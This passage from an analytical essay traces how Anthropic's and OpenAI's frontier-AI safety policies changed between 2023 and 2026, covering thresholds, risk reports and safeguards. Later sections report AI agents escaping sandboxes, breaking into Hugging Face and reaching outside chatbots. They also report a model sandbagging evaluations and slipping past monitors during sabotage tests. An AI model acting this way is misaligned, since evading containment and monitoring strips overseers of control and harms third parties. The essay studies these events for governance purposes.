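The safeguards on use have a better record. In October 2024, seven months before activating the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic published a non-binding design with four layers. It would vary access by user, block dangerous requests and answers in real time with classifiers (smaller AI models that screen text), review conversations afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost and had led it to build much better classifiers. Version 3.4 still commits the company to maintain or improve these protections. This is good evidence for setting rules first, because in 2023 Anthropic described safeguards for a kind of model it did not yet consider itself to have, and the requirement prompted it to build them.

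But a surviving rule can still be applied incompletely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 disclosure that for eleven months it had left its biological weapons filters off in exchanges with contractors. Whatever the contractors were doing, a large amount of use lacked the safeguard, and the public learned about it only because Anthropic had begun publishing regular reports on its risks.

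### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it did not know whether its models had crossed the biological threshold. By 2026 the company called this situation the "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed most of the quick tests but those tests could not show whether the models were dangerous.

Some invented numbers show how a test can lose its value in this way. Suppose that 99 percent of models that could help a novice build a weapon would pass a written test. Among early models that could not help, perhaps 10 percent would pass, because few of them know much biology. If a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous before the test, a pass raises that to about 91 percent. Later models know far more, so perhaps 90 percent of the harmless ones pass as well. A pass on the same test then raises the probability only from 50 to about 52 percent, so it provides almost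 no evidence that a model is dangerous.

The if-then commitment still worked inside the company. Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards, and users got the protected version of the model. Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade competitors and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" made a weak case for that. The 2023 policy had relied on the same threshold both to trigger the company's own precautions and to create agreement among people who had no obligation to believe its tests, and a doubtful result could justify the precautions without persuading those people.

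### Version 3.0 and its conditional promises

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite that separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. At the highest threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious employee with full access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

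Anthropic adopted two new instruments for its own conduct. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models and explain whether their benefits justify it.

The unconditional promise gave way to commitments that depend on competitors. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

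- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

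Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably both the most likely situation and the most dangerous one. Anthropic has not promised to pause in such a race, though version 3.1 makes clearer that it is free to.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met some of its Roadmap goals, launching the ambitious security research projects it had planned and finishing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a harder goal, to build an internal system that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. The company met that goal on October 6, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Public goals can evidently get work done, but the company chooses goals it expects to achieve, and failing to meet one doesn't stop it from training the next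 model.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

Sorting the changes by cause takes some judgement, because Anthropic's own explanations are most of the evidence.

| Commitment in 2023 | What happened to it | Fate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train or deploy without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do | From 2026, promises to delay depend on what competitors do | Loosened | Competition and politics |
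| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when models call for them | Active since May 2025 | Kept | – |
| Follow a detailed list of ASL-3 controls | General standards replaced the list in 2024 | Loosened | Learning |
| Secure ASL-3 models against theft | Anthropic clarified the list of attackers in 2024 and excluded all sophisticated insiders in 2025 | Loosened | Unclear |
| Protect ASL-2 models from distillation (training another model on their outputs) | Removed in 2024, because these models were not yet dangerous enough | Dropped | Learning |
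| Move to ASL-3 if a model can replicate on its own | Prompts further testing since 2024 | Loosened | Learning |
| Test at least every three months | Six months from 2024; Risk Reports every three to six months from 2026 | Loosened | Mostly learning |
| Use tests specified in advance, with a sixfold buffer | An overall case for safety replaced them in 2024 | Dropped | Learning |
| Define the next level's tests in advance | Removed in 2025 | Dropped | Mixed |
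| Fill in ASL-4 and above | A recommended "strong argument" replaced the levels in 2026 | Dropped | Mixed |
| Have a Responsible Scaling Officer oversee the policy | Wider duties from 2024 | Tightened | Learning |

Most of the changes came from learning, and most of those concerned measurements and triggers, as the co-evolution view predicts. The provisions for models that nobody had built were the least successful, since Anthropic never finished writing them. The ASL-3 safeguards lasted, which fits the ex ante view. Anthropic also loosened its central promise without discovering that it had been wrong about the danger, which fits that view too.

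### Whether the company broke its word

Anthropic defends the rewrite by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do research on the best models and influence other developers. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that judged RAND's highest security standard, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, and it deserves some credit for openly changing the promise instead.

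Holden Karnofsky, who defended the looser commitments in 2026, had advised in his 2024 primer that such promises include an escape clause in case a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. On this reasoning, Anthropic's mistake was to promise more in 2023 than one company could deliver.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. The policy's wording gives the charge some support, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors pressed on, "has not yet arisen". An escape clause of the kind Karnofsky described would have kept the promise in force until that situation arose, but Version 3.0 removed the promise beforehand. Anthropic could also have made the competition argument in 2023, when several companies were already racing to build better models. By 2026, however,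 the upper levels were close enough to matter and governments had not stepped in to help.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have rewritten the policy to avoid making a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, though the timing could suggest that it did. Crossing a threshold for automating AI research would have required the company to make that case. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, but it published a report on sabotage risks that day anyway.

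The charge seems right in that Anthropic made an unconditional promise and then withdrew it. Whether the company should have kept it is a separate question. Pausing alone might have achieved little, and careless competitors are a real danger. But a promise gives the public little protection if its maker withdraws it when it is about to become hard to keep, even for good reasons. That problem is worse for rules written early, because nobody yet knows how hard they will be to keep.

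### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic has rewritten the policy's threshold for automated research more often than any other part. The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that each generation helps build the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Other new dangers could then appear before anyone had prepared for them.

Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split it into one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers, which are different because doubling research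 work doesn't necessarily double the progress it produces. Version 3.1 specified the speed of progress.

The doubling is also multiplicative. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute and uses it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means two ninefold gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Version 3.4, in July 2026, dealt with a subtler case, in which AI help offsets slower growth in money and chips. For example, the company might manage only a threefold gain in a year without AI, but still manage ninefold with it. That is twice the rate of progress possible without AI, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one (3 × 3 = 9), but it is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might continue at the same pace instead of speeding up. The company conceded that the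 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under the current text, a company's models cross the threshold in either of two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress. The doubling counts only if it exceeds both the rate the company would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

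These revisions look mostly like learning. Each one dealt with a real ambiguity, and it would have been hard to foresee them all in 2023. But the July change narrowed the trigger, and it took effect one week before the company would next assess its models against it.

### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy, arguing that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed that the risk was low, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One problem was that the report gave too little attention to how much AI might accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

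The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered models as of July 15. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The report also discussed Model 2, a system that Anthropic had no plans to offer to the public. A rule that applied only from public release would not have covered it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, since the company was disclosing alarming things that it could have kept to itself.

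The terms of outside review have also changed quickly. In April 2026, version 3.2 improved them by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, request a review and approve the reviewer. Version 3.4 requires external review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the research threshold. This is a weak safeguard because reviewers should check that judgment too.

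Anthropic invited reviewers before the policy required it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The company shared far more data for a deeper investigation that METR published in November. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered.

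METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers speed up their own work. This concern is reasonable if the danger is a race between developers, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

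METR also checked the August report against its confidential version. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was accelerating its work "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the confidential version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the confidential version implied a factor of 1.97.

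METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

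The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. This is another zone of ambiguity, in a different field and with a numerical threshold. More precise wording clarified what the company was trying to measure but didn't make the measurement more precise.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, which had to describe risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of one paragraph in the prospectus. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

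A day before that last filing, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Benchmark results show acceleration only after the research that caused it, so including expectations makes the trigger earlier and probably better.

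However, outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the policy's web page, where the latest entry was still the August Risk Report.

The decision's requirements are also unclear. At this threshold the company plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans stronger security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. None of these plans is a promise to stop. Some other duties apply only to individual models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had just concluded that its newest model hadn't. In the November filing the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

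When Anthropic introduced this threshold in 2024, it still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so crossing the threshold had stricter consequences then than now. A company can more easily admit reaching a threshold if doing so doesn't oblige it to stop work, which may partly explain why the admission came as early as it did.

### Fourteen days

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, joint efforts by democratic governments and industry to control the pace, and coordination with China.

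At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first voluntary step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

Anthropic wrote this rule after it had begun the practice the rule governs, using its models to help build their successors. Perhaps for that reason, the rule is much easier to apply than the research threshold. Staff need to know only when training ended and whether the work is meant to make future models more capable, though the second will sometimes be difficult to judge.

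Fourteen days is also very short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and attributed the gap to commercial pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost too inadequate for words, and supposed that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months at the length Amodei recommended.

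Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted the premise that careful operation and moderate caution could reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

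Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei stressed that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security work during that time and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

In February, Anthropic said it couldn't promise to pause alone because careless competitors would then set the pace. Nine months later it delayed a model alone and used the time well. This suggests that a company at the frontier can manage a short unilateral delay, so Anthropic could probably have promised one in version 3.0. It doesn't show that the company could sustain a delay long enough to meet the recommendations it makes to the rest of the industry.

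## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has long held that developers learn to make AI safe partly by releasing it in stages, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The company began doing this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. It published a small version in February, citing the risk of misuse, then released larger ones over the following months while it watched how people used them. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum that iterative deployment had driven much of the company's understanding.

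Iterative deployment puts the co-evolution view into business practice. It works for harms that show up after release and are small enough to survive. A company can learn about spam by watching how spammers use its model, but it can't responsibly use that method for engineered pandemics.

OpenAI recognised this limit. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), released twelve days after Mądry's statement, aimed to develop the science of catastrophic risk "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary". In a footnote to the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI accepted that new kinds of severe risk may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". So the company planned to learn about ordinary harms before setting rules for them, but to set rules for catastrophic harms before any occurred.

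### The beta

The beta version of the framework covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included self-replication and AI research. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every area, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below (OpenAI, 2023).

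Suppose a model could help someone who had taken one introductory biology course make a weapon. Its rating without safeguards would be high. If OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests and the same tests then rated it medium, the company could release it.

Little of the relevant practice existed in December 2023. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative" and left the test details to a scorecard it planned to update often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document as better than expected, but found it vague in several places and thought the critical thresholds were too high.

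The cybersecurity threshold supports that complaint. A model could reach the critical level by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) "across all software projects" without human help. Read literally, this criterion would have excluded a model that could break into every bank and power station but not into one obscure program. A model could also reach the critical level by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-protected targets from a general instruction, which was a more realistic test.

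### What version 2 changed

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the medium and high ceilings in an update for the Paris AI summit, but it replaced them two months later.

| Subject | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Rating of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model | Harder to check |
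| Development | Rating of high or below with safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Clearer |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other company policies | Looser |
| Self-replication | Part of a tracked area | Under research, with no threshold | Looser |
| Critical cyber ability | Zero-days in all software | Zero-days in many well-protected critical systems | Stricter |
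| Critical biological ability | Includes helping anyone to make a known weapon | Drops that route | Looser |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | Looser |
| Independent audits of tests | Promised | When OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | Lower priority | Looser |

Some of the changes came from experience. The beta called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI could by then improve its models through better reasoning, sometimes without a major new training run. Training compute had therefore become a poorer guide to when a model needed testing. OpenAI moved to automated tests that it could run more often, with slower expert studies to check them.

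The company also stopped relying on capability tests of models with their safeguards on, an approach it now called "flawed". A model trained to refuse will do badly on such a test even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals. Instead, staff write a Safeguards Report that identifies how the harm could happen and gives evidence that safeguards block each route. Anthropic had made a similar move from test results to arguments six months earlier, with the same drawback for outsiders.

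OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks because it failed new criteria for inclusion. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI thought many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions. Karnofsky had already noted in his primer that if-then commitments suit gradual harm poorly. But after the change, no level of persuasive ability triggers a duty under the framework.

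AI self-improvement became its own tracked area. A model is Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI doesn't define further, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before a model met the second condition. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so a model could cross it while remaining well short of OpenAI's.

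The clause on rivals came ten months before Anthropic made a similar argument about careless competitors in 2026. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would satisfy it. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its 2026 announcements about Astra, the first model it considered Critical.

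Coggins and co-authors (2025) titled their paper on version 2 *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, and the framework's governance rules support that conclusion. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions, may accept any remaining risk and may act without the group. The board of directors can reverse those decisions. A rule that one executive can set aside is not a guarantee. Few voluntary policies would meet that standard, though, and such a rule might still change what a company does.

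### An instruction to stop

Version 2 had very little detail on Critical models. Its tables of example safeguards covered only the High level, one below Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework again before it had any.

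Anthropic also left its higher safety levels undefined. OpenAI's version is a rather clever way to write a rule early, because people who can't yet describe adequate safeguards can still agree that nobody should proceed without them. Its weakness is that the company itself decides when it has specified the safeguards well enough, and the longer it delays, the more reason it has to decide quickly.

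### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during a test of their hacking ability and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of executing code and reviewed each workload before deciding whether it could resume.

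Until then the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It considered these the riskiest activities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all training and other use of models with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

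OpenAI had foreseen much of this in writing. In version 2 of the framework, it warned that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. Its examples of safeguards included isolation, limited internet access and monitoring of agents' actions. But it described these examples as illustrations, and at the High level for cybersecurity it required safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment".

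A capability test is not a deployment in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's rules treated tests as a way to find out whether a model was dangerous, and barely addressed the danger of running them. Version 2 instructed testers to use a model with hardly any refusals and the best available tools, in order to measure its full ability. This was a sound way to measure ability, but it meant that staff used models in an especially dangerous form for work that the safeguard rules barely covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards then in place for customers would have prevented the incident.

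Iterative deployment couldn't have taught OpenAI this lesson either, because the harm occurred before the company had released anything.

### Four weeks in August

Astra, a different model, had no part in the July incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

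On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads. The company wrote that it needed "a broader approach" that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

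OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28 and designated Astra Critical on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

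In the same announcement, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's announcements allow a rough match between what it stopped in 2026 and why:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
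| Two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Mainly the incident |
| From August 7 | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Possible Critical ability |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and testing of the most capable models | A second escape |

### Whether OpenAI obeyed the halt clause

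The answer depends on when the clause took effect. On August 7, OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule out Astra being Critical. Version 2 requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it requires a halt only at the Critical threshold itself. By the time OpenAI formally placed Astra above that threshold, it had already decided that its safeguards were good enough, so on this timeline the clause never applied.

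That may be innocent, since careful testing takes weeks. But it leaves a loophole for any company that keeps gathering evidence about a model's ability until the safeguards are ready.

Counting from August 7, OpenAI did less than the clause required. It stopped the work that fell short of the new controls and let other work on Astra continue, while it was still moving workloads to the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework required OpenAI to halt development, not slow it.

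OpenAI can reasonably argue that a selective halt fitted the danger better. Each workload waited until its own controls were ready, and safety research moved to the secure environments first. A complete stop would also have delayed the work that made Astra better behaved. The beta explicitly exempted development that improves safety, but OpenAI left that exemption out of version 2's clause. On balance, the company followed the purpose of its rule more closely than the wording.

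### What filled the blank

OpenAI chose its safeguards for the Critical level while applying them, and described them in announcements as it went. During development, it isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its reasoning and actions, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For customer use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, monitored its use of tools, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

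Most of these are stronger versions of safeguards that OpenAI had listed for High models in 2025, so that list was a fairly good forecast. The biggest change was that monitoring now covered all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and all use of Astra with tools. This took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a lot for a safeguard when chips are scarce.

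The evidence that these measures worked is encouraging but incomplete. After the July incident, OpenAI built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards applied to customer use, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

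An 8.5 percent failure rate is still substantial when someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a person who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the other safeguards may stop some that the model doesn't refuse, but the possibility of repeated attempts is why OpenAI also needs to notice and restrict suspicious accounts.

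OpenAI had made monitoring central to its new safeguards just as its models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

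### Rule-following or reaction

Supporters of the ex ante view can fairly claim Astra as a success. OpenAI first drafted the cyber threshold in 2023, when few people would have expected a model to reach it within three years, and lowered it to a more usable level in 2025. In August 2026 the threshold led OpenAI to pause part of the work on its most advanced model for two weeks. OpenAI followed this voluntary rule despite commercial pressure. It and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a few days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made one unnecessary.

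The co-evolution side can answer that the incident mattered at least as much. In September, OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, and what happened in July may have made the company readier to act on Astra's test results. OpenAI also faced internal pressure. Its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause.

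The strongest evidence for the co-evolution view is that OpenAI had to widen the scope of its monitoring and work out the safeguards for Critical models under pressure, even though the threshold had identified the right kind of danger.

The revision rule failed too. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after it could no longer rule out that one had. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which did not replace the Preparedness Framework. Under the beta, the preparedness team was supposed to check that the thresholds kept up with new models and to propose changes, with the evidence for and against them. OpenAI dissolved that team in July, The Next Web reported.

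### The September escape

On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

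Under a rule OpenAI described in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the September alert was highest-priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

The new system's detection worked, but its response did not. The beta's yearly drills, which were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies, would have given people practice in responding. In 2025 OpenAI gave the drills lower priority in favour of having testers continuously attack its safeguards, which finds holes in a system but doesn't necessarily rehearse what people do after an alert. Nobody can know whether drills would have shortened the delay, but dropping them looks like a mistake.

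OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until October 1 and said it would not resume training the model involved. No capability threshold prompted the pause, which was broader than the halt the company had imposed when it thought Astra might be Critical.

### Safety cases and the rewrite

During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI published the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

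This would change what triggers the safeguards as well as the safeguards themselves. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's strictest duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability, so they can fail to apply to a model it underestimates, as happened in July. Under the guidelines, the duty would begin with the training run, regardless of what anyone believes about the model. The drawback is that harmless runs would also need the paperwork.

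On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, and the resumption of frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Using models to search for gaps therefore seems better than trying to write a complete list of containment measures.

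OpenAI also began letting outsiders assess it from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring this way. The arrangements include secure on-site access, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. This partly restores the independent audits that OpenAI promised in the beta and made discretionary in version 2. It also separates the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rules, as the successful American regulators in the study by McCray and colleagues did, although OpenAI's leaders still make the decisions.

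Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research through internal use to release, with a review before a model moves to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and that it had concluded from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. A central system can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have removed only part of the delay in September, because a halt still depends on a person giving the order or an automatic system working.

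OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices when it published the September guidelines. In the meantime, anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI required of a Critical model had to combine version 2 with a series of announcements. Those announcements are more detailed than version 2 and much closer to what the company does, but they are scattered, and it is less clear which parts are commitments and which describe current practice that OpenAI could change without saying so.

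OpenAI has meanwhile proposed a new rule long before the practice it would govern exists. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such a rule would need a measure of how far a system exceeds human ability, which will probably be harder to define than the thresholds OpenAI has already had to rewrite.

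## Laws on general-purpose AI in Europe and the United States

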